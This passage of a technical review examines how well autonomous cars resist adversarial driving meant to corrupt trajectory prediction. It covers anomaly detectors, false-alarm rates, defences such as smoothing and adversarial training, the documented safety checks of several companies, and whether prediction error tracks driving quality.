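and independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the positions produce an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$ in the acceleration. Position errors of 5 cm thus add about 0.5 m/s² of noise at two positions per second, but about 12 m/s² at ten. Tracking software in a real car filters out much of this noise, but the filtering would also remove some of the unevenness that the detector looks for. The detector may therefore do worse on live data.

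Zhang and colleagues also trained a support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, on the size and direction of the acceleration, but it did worse than the simple threshold. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* reports that an SVM on acceleration did only somewhat better than guessing in a similar test, which used attacks of the 2022 type on Argoverse 1 and 2.

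The same paper proposes two detectors that use more information. Both use a neural network to summarise the vehicle's movement, the map and the nearby traffic in 128 numbers. One detector learns from labelled examples of attacks and normal driving. It compresses the summary to 32 numbers so that normal scenes end up close together and far from the attacks, and an SVM then separates the two groups.

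The other detector compresses each scene to ten numbers and then reconstructs the movement from them. Some of the numbers represent the driver's apparent intention (straight on, left or right) and the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Because the detector was trained only on normal driving, it should reconstruct unusual movements badly, so it flags any movement with a large reconstruction error.

The table shows each detector's ROC AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal movement. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The one-class SVM is trained only on normal movements and learns a boundary around them.

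| Detector | Learns from | Argoverse 1, any direction | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, any direction | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | Attacks and normal driving | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Learned separation | Attacks and normal driving | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM | Normal driving | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Learned reconstruction | Normal driving | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

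This partly supports the 2024 objection. A detector trained on similar attacks can tell them from normal driving very well. But simple checks on acceleration, which worked fairly well on Apolloscape, hardly worked here. One possible reason is that the limits on the Apolloscape attacks allowed unusually harsh acceleration, which made them easier to spot.

A manufacturer cannot train a detector on attacks that nobody has invented yet. When the researchers trained the learned separation on sideways attacks and tested it on attacks in any direction, its ROC AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Its F1 score, measured at a threshold where it catches 80% of attacks, fell from 0.81 to 0.70. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with precision, the share of flags that are correct, so this drop means precision fell from about 82% to 62%. One of the reported F1 scores, 0.99 for sideways attacks on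 Argoverse 2, must be a mistake or refer to another threshold, because a detector that catches 80% of attacks cannot score above 0.89.

The study counted a movement as an attack only if it caused an ADE above 5 m or a sideways error above 1.5 m, so its results provide little information about subtler movements. The hidden lane change in the 2022 study had an ADE of 1.22 m, far below the 5 m limit.

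More recent work scores whole scenes instead of single vehicles. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, used 28,982 scenes from NGSIM motorway recordings. They trained a transformer to forecast the movements of a car and up to six neighbours over 2.5 seconds, and compared the forecasts with the vehicles' actual movements. Each vehicle's score at a given moment is its position error plus half its speed error. In the version they preferred, the scene's score is the largest of these scores.

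The detector was designed to find risky scenes for use in testing, not to catch attackers, and it was not tried on adversarial movements. The share of scenes to flag (10%, 15% or 20%) was chosen in advance, so it is not a measured false positive rate. Higher scores were only weakly associated with greater physical danger, with rank correlations of 0.31 for a measure of how harshly vehicles closed in on each other and −0.24 for the shortest time to collision. The weak correlation is not entirely a fault, since the method found 388 anomalous scenes that simpler measures had missed. The main drawback for use in a moving car is that the score is available only after the 2.5 seconds have passed, by which time the planner may already have acted on the bad forecast.

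Another approach is to ignore forecast errors that do not affect the car. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a detector that raises a flag only when the observed cost to the car is high compared with the costs the forecasts implied. It would probably not react to a badly forecast vehicle two lanes away, which would avoid many useless alarms. But it would probably also miss a false forecast of a lane change, because the outcome is better than forecast, even though the car may have braked hard unnecessarily. The paper derives upper limits on the detector's false positive and false negative rates for identifying unusually high costs, but not for identifying whether someone caused them on purpose.

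### What false alarms do to a detector

Very few of the drivers around a self-driving car are likely to be trying to mislead it, so even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a car uses Zhang and colleagues' threshold detector and has 20 vehicles in view. With a false positive rate of 27%, it flags about five of them at each check. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that one movement in a million is hostile. Out of a million movements, the detector then catches 0.88 hostile ones on average and flags about 270,000 normal ones. The number of false alarms for each real one is

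$$\frac{0.27\times 999{,}999}{0.88\times 1}\approx 307{,}000 .$$

This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so many attacks. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, detectors that did little better than guessing still had a precision of about 25%, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the test movements were attacks. If so, the best detector on attacks in any direction, which had a precision of 82%, had a false positive rate of about 6%. If one movement in a million were hostile, only about one in 75,000 of that detector's alarms would be real.

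If the car brakes or pulls over after every flag, even one false alarm an hour is a lot. A car that checks 20 vehicles every three seconds makes 24,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm an hour means a false positive rate of about 0.004%. The threshold detector would raise about 6,500 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues' 100 scenes per dataset are far too few to measure such a low rate, because one false alarm among 100 normal movements would already be a rate of 1%.

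We can still make a rough extrapolation by assuming that the anomaly scores of attacks and of normal movements follow bell curves of the same width. The published results then determine how far apart the curves are, and therefore how many attacks the detector would catch with a stricter threshold.

| Detector and attacks | Caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration threshold, Apolloscape | 30% | 10% | 2% |
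| Learned separation, any direction, Argoverse 1 | 41% | 16% | 3% |
| Learned separation, sideways, Argoverse 1 | 72% | 43% | 15% |

These figures are estimates, not test results, and they may be too optimistic. Lyu and colleagues found that most scenes in ordinary traffic have low anomaly scores, but a few have very high ones. A detector would need an even higher threshold to avoid flagging those scenes. A detector with a tolerable false alarm rate would therefore probably miss most of the benchmark attacks, at least if the car braked at every flag. This is a good reason not to dismiss the 2022 results on the grounds that the attacks are easy to detect. Testing a detector only on attacks designed without regard to it may also make it look better than it is, because an attacker who takes it into account can look for movements it doesn't flag.

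The car could wait for several flags in a row before reacting. If the flags were independent, requiring three would cut the threshold detector's false positive rate from 27% to 2% and its true positive rate from 88% to 68%. But they are not independent, because a driver who brakes unevenly is likely to do so again a few seconds later, so the false positive rate would fall by less.

False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is milder than braking. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that only smooths the flagged track before making the forecast. It reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the error on normal data by 6%. A false positive rate of 27% may be acceptable for smoothing, but the benefit is also small.

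### Making the predictor harder to mislead

Smoothing averages each observed position with several neighbouring ones. In the earlier example of a car driving straight, moving its last position 0.2 m sideways shifted the end of a simple forecast by 2.6 m. Averaging each position with the two before it would reduce the 0.2 m to 0.07 m and the error at the end to about 0.9 m. It would also shrink the first sign of a real lane change by the same proportion, so smoothing can make ordinary forecasts worse.

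Data augmentation adds randomly altered movements to the training data, so that the network learns not to overreact to small irregularities. Adversarial training uses the attack itself. In each round, a program searches for the change that most harms the forecast, and then adjusts the network so that it forecasts correctly despite the change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L(X+\delta,\,Y).$$

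Here $X$ is the observed history, $Y$ the actual future, $\delta$ the change, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the forecast error.

The table below compares results from three studies. Zhang and colleagues tested smoothing and augmentation on their three predictors with Apolloscape. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated those tests on AgentFormer with nuScenes and also tested adversarial training. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues used the LaneGCN predictor and three datasets, including Argoverse 1. In each cell, the first figure is the change in error under attack and the second is the change in error on normal data. The Apolloscape figures average several kinds of error, and the others are for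 ADE.

| Defence | Apolloscape | nuScenes | Argoverse 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing all tracks, without retraining | −13%, +28% | −13%, +30% | −16%, +17% |
| Smoothing only flagged tracks | −12%, +6% | −11%, +9% | – |
| Augmentation and smoothing during training | −26%, +11% | −23%, +15% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | – | −21%, +38% | −27%, +17% |
| Adversarial training adapted to trajectories | – | −67%, +5% | −32%, +22% |

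The first two columns agree closely where they overlap, even though the studies used different predictors and datasets. The studies share a co-author, however, so they are not fully independent. Smoothing and augmentation give modest protection, but smoothing all tracks without retraining reduces accuracy on normal data more than it improves accuracy under attack.

Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results of standard adversarial training to randomness in the predictors. Many predictors use random numbers to produce several possible futures, which interferes with the search for harmful changes, so the network is trained on weak attacks. They therefore fixed the random part at its most likely value during the search. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, this reduced the ADE under attack from 9.20 m with standard adversarial training to 4.35 m. They also trained on unaltered data alongside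 the attacks, penalised large shifts in the network's internal summary of the scene, and added realistic artificial movements. Together these steps reduced the ADE on normal data from 2.55 m to 2.11 m, close to the original 2.05 m.

Some of the 67% reduction is probably protection against movements that no car could make. The attack in this study could shift each recorded position by up to 1 m and did not have to respect the limits of a real vehicle. It raised the full AgentFormer's ADE from 1.86 m to 8.57 m. In *AdvDO*, where a car could drive the altered paths, the same predictor's ADE on nuScenes rose only to 3.39 m.

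Jiao and colleagues added information about driver behaviour to the training, similar to that used in the reconstruction detector described above. In their results table, errors under attack fell by 26% to 73%, depending on the dataset and the direction of the attack. Errors on normal data rose by between 5% (on Apolloscape) and 52% (on Argoverse 2, where ADE went from 0.79 m to 1.20 m). Mixing normal scenes into the training made this increase smaller but weakened the protection against attacks.

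The protection from adversarial training also depends on which attacks the network was trained on. Under attacks in any direction, the predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on Argoverse 1 was 5.16 m without adversarial training, 4.02 m after training on sideways attacks only, and 3.24 m after training on attacks in any direction.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests a method that can work without retraining. The software makes 20 copies of the observed history, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting forecasts. With $f$ as the original predictor, $x$ as the history and $\varepsilon_i$ as the noise, the new forecast is

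$$g(x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} f(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

The researchers added noise to copies of each trajectory, changing either the positions or the acceleration and steering behind them. Changing the acceleration and steering should produce fewer impossible turns. If an attack relies on a precise sequence of positions, the noise disrupts it in most of the copies.

The results varied widely. For the predictor ADAPT, mild noise on acceleration and steering reduced ADE under the strongest attack from 2.95 m to 1.43 m on L-GAP, a set of left turns recorded in a driving simulator, and normal forecasts stayed as accurate as before. For Trajectron++, also on L-GAP, mild noise on the positions hardly helped, reducing ADE from 2.06 m to 2.02 m. On the roundabout recordings of rounD, retraining Trajectron++ with noise reduced its ADE under attack from 6.34 m to 1.10 m but raised its normal ADE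 from 0.12 m to 0.38 m. The abstract's claim that the method does not compromise normal accuracy is therefore too strong, and the paper's discussion names this combination as an exception. Too much noise could also make normal forecasts much worse. In one setting, ADAPT's normal ADE on L-GAP rose from 1.17 m to 6.58 m.

The attacks may not have accounted for the averaging. With mild noise, ADAPT's error on L-GAP was 1.56 m when the attacker could move the path by up to 0.5 m, but 1.43 m when the limit was 1 m. An effective search aimed at the smoothed predictor should cause at least as much error under the larger limit. The defence may therefore protect less well against an attacker who knows about it.

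Unless a detector switches them on, these defences affect every forecast, so a small loss of accuracy on normal data can outweigh a large gain under attack when attacks are rare. Cao and colleagues' training reduced AgentFormer's ADE by 5.71 m under attack but raised it by 0.09 m on normal data. Assuming a metre of error is equally harmful in both cases, the training is worthwhile only if more than about 1.6% of movements are hostile. For Jiao and colleagues' training on Argoverse 2, the threshold is about 18%.

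The harm done by a metre of error depends on its timing and direction, both of which an attacker can choose. In Zhang and colleagues' braking case, augmentation and smoothing during training reduced the average leftward error only from 1.27 m to 0.91 m. The forecast path still crossed the self-driving car's path, but the required deceleration fell from 12 m/s² to 6 m/s², which is hard braking but within the ability of an ordinary car.

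## What is known about the checks that deployed vehicles run

The argument that a real car would flag the benchmark attacks depends on deployed cars having an anomaly detector for other drivers' movements. The companies' published descriptions of their systems do not support this assumption. The many checks they describe running while the car drives look for faults in the car or danger in its planned path, so another car that drives oddly without becoming a collision risk would not trigger them.

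Deployed vehicles may have a detector for attacks on trajectory prediction even if no public document describes one. A company has commercial reasons to keep such a detector secret, and describing how it works would help attackers. A large neural network might also respond sensibly to erratic driving without a separate component to detect it. Still, anyone who dismisses the benchmark results because a detector would catch the attacks is relying on something that no company is known to have documented.

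### What the companies write about erratic drivers

Waymo (2020) says in its safety report that its prediction software forecasts many possible paths for each road user and that its planner drives defensively, for instance by staying out of other drivers' blind spots. The software might therefore forecast a wider range of paths for an erratic driver, and the planner might leave that driver more room, even if no part of the system labels the driver as abnormal.

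Waymo (2022) also tests how its software responds when another driver runs a red light or suddenly changes lanes. This is a test method and doesn't run in the car. It also covers only real dangers created by other drivers. In a false cut-in, the other car does nothing dangerous, and the harm comes from the self-driving car's own reaction.

The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) has published the framework of its safety case (the argument that its vehicles are safe enough to operate). The framework lists five software functions: localisation (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning and control. An additional layer checks for collisions. The list does not include a detector for unusual behaviour by other road users.

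Pham and colleagues' description of Apollo's prediction module does not include an anomaly detector either, although there could be one elsewhere in the system.

### Fault monitors and plausibility checks

Much of the documented monitoring concerns faults. Waymo (2017) reported that its cars could run thousands of checks each second to diagnose problems. If the main computer fails, a second one brings the car to a safe stop. Zoox's vehicles have onboard safety monitors and duplicate hardware that keeps critical systems working after a fault. According to Scale AI's *How Zoox builds autonomous vehicles from the wheels up*, the sensors' fields of view overlap so the car can keep driving if one group of sensors fails.

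An adversarial trajectory would not trigger monitors of this kind, because nothing in the car is broken. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software run without error. An adversarial trajectory is a problem of nominal safety, because it can make the forecast wrong even when the sensors measure the other car correctly and the computer runs the network correctly.

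Plausibility checks test whether a detected object or its measured speed is likely to be real. There is little public information about these checks in commercial vehicles, but the documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes some. Autoware's *Collision Detector* module reports an error only after it has detected a collision continuously for 0.2 seconds, and clears the error only after five seconds without a detected collision. The 0.2-second delay filters out brief sensor errors, but it would not filter out a misleading manoeuvre that lasts several seconds, because the other car really is making it.

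A limit on plausible acceleration would not help much either, because it would have to allow for another driver's emergency stop, at perhaps 8 m/s². The accelerations in SA-Attack never exceeded 1.8 m/s².

### A safe following distance, step by step

An independent collision check evaluates the car's own actions without relying on the main system's forecasts. A well-documented example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company. RSS formalises five rules of careful driving, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind. It assumes the worst that the other driver could reasonably do. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that this assumption removes the need to estimate that driver's intentions.

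For a car following another in the same lane, the check works as follows.

1. The car measures its own speed $v_r$, the speed $v_f$ of the car in front, and the gap between them.
2. It calculates the smallest safe gap. The calculation assumes that the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car speeds up at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops.
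3. If the real gap is at least this large, the check demands nothing.
4. If the gap is smaller, the car has the response time to react and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that is already standing still must not set off.

The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+ ,$$

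where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). As an illustration, let the response time be 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 5 m/s² and the front car's hardest braking 8 m/s². Then

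$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+44.1-25=29.35\text{ m}.$$

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model, including the same-direction case. But the guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 34.35 m, so a car that keeps only 30 m could hit it. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this weakness, but it would raise the gap to 54.35 m and treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that option because traffic could not flow normally, and argue that regulation should set the values.

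The check also depends on accurate measurements. If the car in the example measures the front car's speed as 15 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the required gap grows from 29.35 m to 40.3 m, and a car following at a safe distance of 35 m brakes unnecessarily.

### Which wrong forecasts the check makes harmless

In the first example, the prediction module forecasts that the front car will keep its speed, but the front car brakes suddenly. The self-driving car is 30 m behind. As the front car slows, the required gap grows beyond 30 m, and the check makes the self-driving car brake regardless of the forecast. Even in the worst case the formula allows, the self-driving car stops with 0.65 m to spare.

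The check gives less complete protection when the forecast misses a lane change. Suppose a car moves in 20 m ahead at the same speed, leaving a gap more than 9 m too short. If that driver then keeps a steady speed, the self-driving car carries on for its half-second response time, then brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², for about 0.4 s. This slows it to 18 m/s, at which point the gap is safe again.

But if the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the car is in the lane, the self-driving car has 45 m in which to stop. It travels 10 m of that during its response time, and to avoid a crash it would then have to brake at about 5.7 m/s² or more, which is harder than the rule's minimum. Under RSS, the driver who cut in recklessly would be to blame for such a crash. RSS is meant to ensure that the self-driving car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one. The full model also defines a safe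 sideways distance, so the self-driving car could start to respond before the other car has finished changing lane.

The check does not, however, prevent needless braking. For each nearby car, the rule sets an upper limit on the self-driving car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest of these limits. Braking at 12 m/s², as in Zhang and colleagues' false cut-in, is a negative acceleration below any such limit. Braking that hard would therefore endanger the driver behind without breaking the rule.

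Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude the following driver from the calculation because requiring a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from the rear could conflict with its duty to brake for a car in front. The model would then have to cover all vehicles together, which takes more computing power and a different kind of proof.

Following the same rule might protect the driver behind, but only if the car in front brakes no harder than the rule assumes. A car braking at 12 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 16.7 m, instead of the 25 m it needs at 8 m/s², and a follower who has kept exactly 29.35 m could have about 8 m too little room. Most cars cannot brake that hard. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less, the follower would be safe at that distance, which is about a second and a half of driving, but many people follow more closely.

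### How independent the companies' own checks are

Zoox's collision check comes closest to a fully separate system. It uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe or whether to intervene. According to a Zoox job notice, *Senior Software Engineer*, the check runs in parallel with the main driving software and processes raw sensor data with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning. It looks for near-collisions along the intended path. A wrong forecast in the main system would probably not directly cause an error in the check, although the check's own neural networks could make other mistakes.

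*Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), a Zoox patent application, already described a secondary system that avoids a collision when the primary one has a problem. According to the abstract published by the European Patent Office (2022), the secondary system can take control in response to a potential collision or an error in the primary system. A patent application shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what its cars run.

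It is harder to tell how independent Waymo's check is. The company calls its validation layer independent and separate, but the layer is based on AI. Waymo also says that the part of its model that forecasts other road users' behaviour produces signals for validating the car's path. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, one misleading movement might affect both the forecast and the check. A shared failure is much less likely if the layer relies mainly on measured positions and fixed physical limits. Waymo's posts do not give enough detail to tell which it relies on.

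NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a layer that developers can add to any driving software to monitor the car's own actions and prevent unacceptable ones. Tesla's cars have simpler protections for a human driver. According to Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, the car warns of a likely frontal collision, brakes to reduce the impact, and limits acceleration when an object is directly ahead.

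Autoware's documentation is the most detailed. In *Autonomous Emergency Braking*, the module first predicts the car's own path. It then takes obstacles from the lidar points, the prediction module's object data or both, estimates the speed of the closest one, uses the RSS distance to check for a collision, and sends an emergency stop signal if it finds one. With lidar points alone, the check uses no forecast of another driver's behaviour, but adding the prediction module's data makes it partly dependent on such forecasts. An older version of the documentation, *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, assumes speeds of only about 15 km/h, far below those in the example above.

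One Autoware module does limit hard braking. According to the software catalogue ROS Index, the module plans a stop in front of an obstacle, calculates the braking required, and cancels the stop if the braking would be too strong, because its designers did not intend it for emergencies. With any realistic threshold, a rule like this would have cancelled the 12 m/s² stop for the false cut-in. It would also cancel an equally hard stop for a real obstacle, leaving emergency braking as the remaining protection.

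### Remote staff and later review

Remote staff can help a car that is stuck, but they are unlikely to help during an attack that lasts a few seconds. Zoox's vehicles request assistance in very complex situations. Staff can, for example, approve or suggest a route, but they do not drive the vehicle, which remains responsible for every driving decision. Three seconds gives a person little time to receive a request and understand the scene, and a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m in that time.

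A collision can also trigger human attention. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concerns Zoox vehicles that could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside them and drive off from a stop. It mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts the remote team. That system may limit the harm after a collision, but it does nothing to prevent one.

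Waymo also uses a program called the Critic to find undesirable driving by its cars, on the road and in simulation. Waymo has tuned it to assess, among other things, how comfortable the braking feels. The company generates better responses to the problems the Critic finds and uses them to retrain the driving software. If someone repeatedly made Waymo's cars brake for no reason, the Critic might well detect the pattern. Retraining might then make the trick less effective, but it would come too late to protect the first car targeted or the driver behind it.

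### What the companies have not published

None of the checks in the table flags another driver's movement merely because it is unusual.

| System | What the documented checks look for | What happens when they trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Faults; collisions, physical limits and traffic law on the car's planned path | Backup computer stops the car; validation layer acts as a backstop |
| Zoox | Faults; collisions on the planned path | Backup hardware takes over or the car reaches a safe state; collision check intervenes |
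| Mobileye's RSS | Unsafe distance to another road user | Car must brake or otherwise respond until the distance is safe |
| NVIDIA's Safety Force Field | Unacceptable actions by the car itself | Layer prevents the action |
| Tesla | Objects ahead | Car warns, brakes or limits acceleration |
| Autoware | Obstacles on the car's path | Module sends an emergency stop signal |

Apollo is missing because the description by Pham and colleagues covers its prediction module and not its safety checks.

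To estimate how much these checks reduce the danger from an adversarial trajectory, researchers would need to know how often the checks miss a collision, how often they trigger without cause, and how hard the car then brakes. The companies' descriptions do not give these figures. Zoox's framework is more specific than most about methods, but The Next Web (2026) notes that it does not specify how much safer than a human counts as "significantly safer" or what level the fleet has reached. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) also cautions that the framework relies on the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

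Zoox's method for estimating risk has another limitation when the danger is deliberate. Its simulations search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, much as the benchmark attacks search for the largest forecast error. Zoox then weights the results by how often its fleet meets such conditions in real traffic. This weighting makes sense for accidents, but an untried hostile manoeuvre would have a weight close to zero, however dangerous, and would hardly change the estimate. Zoox acknowledges that its main measure does not adequately cover rare situations and tests some of them separately, requiring the robotaxi to do at least as well as a normal human driver. Those tests focus on avoiding collisions, especially with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so a car could pass them and still brake hard because it wrongly predicted a lane change.

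## Whether lower prediction error means better driving

The benchmark attacks matter for safety only if a larger forecast error makes the car drive worse. Several groups have studied that link in simulated traffic without an attacker. Some found that lower error went with better driving, while others found no link or the opposite. Much of the disagreement arises because some groups compared different predictors, some compared different scenes, and others compared successive versions of one model.

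### The dynamics gap

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared eight predictors, from one that assumes every road user keeps a constant speed to neural networks such as LaneGCN. They measured each predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on fixed recordings, and again while a simulated car used its forecasts to drive. The recordings came from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain a mismatch between the two measurements.

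The team used two planners. The simpler one, RVO, treats the forecast paths as certain and chooses a speed that avoids them. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenes with each predictor. Each scene was a 50 m route among randomly placed vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

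Error on the recordings did not reliably track the driving score with either planner. Error measured during the simulation tracked it much better. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what they call the dynamics gap, which can arise like this:

1. The predictor forecasts that a neighbouring car will cut in.
2. The planner slows the self-driving car to make room.
3. The neighbouring driver sees the gap and changes lane, which the driver would not otherwise have done.
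4. The forecast turns out to be right. On a recording, the neighbour would have driven straight on and the same forecast would have been wrong.

With a different predictor, the self-driving car might have kept its speed and the neighbour might have stayed in lane. A predictor's forecasts therefore affect the traffic it later has to predict, whereas a recording contains only the traffic around the original driver.

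Tran and colleagues estimate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. If error tracked driving perfectly, their correlation would be −1. With $r_{\text{rec}}$ as the correlation for error on recordings and $r_{\text{sim}}$ as the one for error in the simulation, the share is

$$\frac{r_{\text{rec}}-r_{\text{sim}}}{r_{\text{rec}}+1}.$$

The changes in correlation that the team reports imply the following values.

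| Error measure | Correlation with driving score, RVO | Correlation with driving score, DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Best-of-six ADE on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE in the simulation | −0.77 | −0.51 |

By the same calculation, scoring the best of six paths instead of a single one accounts for 70% of the mismatch with RVO. Added to the 77%, this exceeds 100%, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the −0.77 correlation exceeds that threshold, so the evidence for the more capable planner is fairly weak.

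In the simulation, prediction error and driving quality can also be correlated for other reasons. A car that brakes erratically makes the people around it harder to predict, so bad driving can cause prediction errors as well as result from them. The team drew the routes at random, and a predictor that happened to get harder routes would have had both a higher error and a lower driving score. Some of the improvement in correlation could therefore appear even if the predictions had little influence on the driving.

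Computing time also affected driving scores. The constant-speed rule takes 0.001 seconds per forecast, LaneGCN takes 0.024, and a method that looks up similar past trajectories takes 0.224. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, the driving scores with these predictors were 0.753, 0.637 and 0.526, respectively. With thirty times as much computing time, they were 0.761, 0.742 and 0.692. A slow predictor leaves the planner less time to find a good plan, which can outweigh the benefit of a better forecast.

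### Easy and difficult scenes

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested one planner with three learned predictors (MTR, Autobot and Wayformer) on far more scenes, 9,059 from nuScenes. They reversed the sign of ADE so that a higher number meant a more accurate forecast, and correlated it with an overall driving score based on collisions, smoothness and efficiency. The correlations were between −0.34 and −0.40, so lower error went with slightly worse driving.

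The team argues that a planner needs more than one accurate path. At a busy junction, it needs to know all the plausible things another driver might do. They therefore propose a score that combines error and diversity:

$$\text{Score}=P_c\,D-(1-P_c)\,\mathrm{ADE},$$

where $D$ measures how widely the forecast paths spread and $P_c$ is the probability, estimated by a separate network, that the scene is critical. This score had a correlation of +0.18 to +0.27 with driving quality.

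Differences between scenes could produce the negative correlations even if inaccurate forecasts don't improve driving. The paper gives a separate correlation for each predictor, which suggests that it compares scenes. Suppose a predictor misjudges every car's speed by 10%. After three seconds, its forecast is off by 4.5 m for a car on an open road at 15 m/s, but by 0.6 m for a car in a queue at 2 m/s. The self-driving car also makes better progress on the open road, so the larger error goes with the higher efficiency.

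A more accurate predictor could still lead to better driving in every scene. Suppose predictor A has an error of 0.2 m in the queue and 2.0 m on the open road, with driving scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Predictor B has errors of 0.4 m and 3.0 m, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8. Both predictors have lower errors but worse driving scores in the queue than on the open road, yet A has a lower error and a better driving score than B in both scenes.

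The individual results fit this explanation. Lower prediction error was associated with lower efficiency (correlations of about −0.3) and jerkier driving (0.18 to 0.34), but had almost no relationship with collisions (0.02 to 0.12), so the findings are poor evidence that accurate forecasts make a car less safe.

The combined score may also partly reflect the type of scene. The network that estimates $P_c$ takes the traffic as input, not the forecasts, so equally good forecasts can get different scores. With an ADE of 2 m and a spread of 0.3, the score is −1.77 if $P_c$ is 0.1 and +0.07 if it is 0.9. When Da and colleagues removed that network, the correlation was no longer consistently positive. Spread alone had a correlation of about +0.6 with driving quality for Autobot and −0.6 for the other two predictors. A correlation of +0.27 is also weak and accounts for only about 7% of the variation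 in driving quality.

### Comparing forecasts in the same scene

Running the same scene twice with different forecasts can reduce the problem of scene difficulty. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues did this in *Closing the Loop* (2025), using 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives. They compared each predictor with an "oracle" that gave the planner the other road users' actual future movements.

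They also used two planners, one that considers only the most probable path of each road user and one that prepares contingency plans for several possible paths. The table shows some of the results, with driving scores from 0 to 1 and the share of scenes in which the self-driving car was at fault for a collision.

| Forecasts | Single-path planner: score | Collisions | Contingency planner: score | Collisions |
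|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual future | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Autobot | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple extrapolation | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

The contingency planner's driving did not get much worse until the best-of-six ADE exceeded about 1.3 m. The single-path planner's driving improved little with lower prediction error. The choice of planner mattered at least as much as the forecasts, because the single-path planner with perfect forecasts scored about the same as the contingency planner with simple extrapolation. The collision rates are weaker evidence about the predictors, since 2% of 50 scenes is a single collision.

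Forecast stability also seemed to matter. Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and the single-path planner drove worst with them, perhaps because it had to keep replanning. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between stability and driving quality, but they used different planners.

In the study by Bouzidi and colleagues, the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the self-driving car did. The study therefore controlled for scene difficulty but left out the dynamics gap. Tran and colleagues included that gap but controlled less closely for difficulty.

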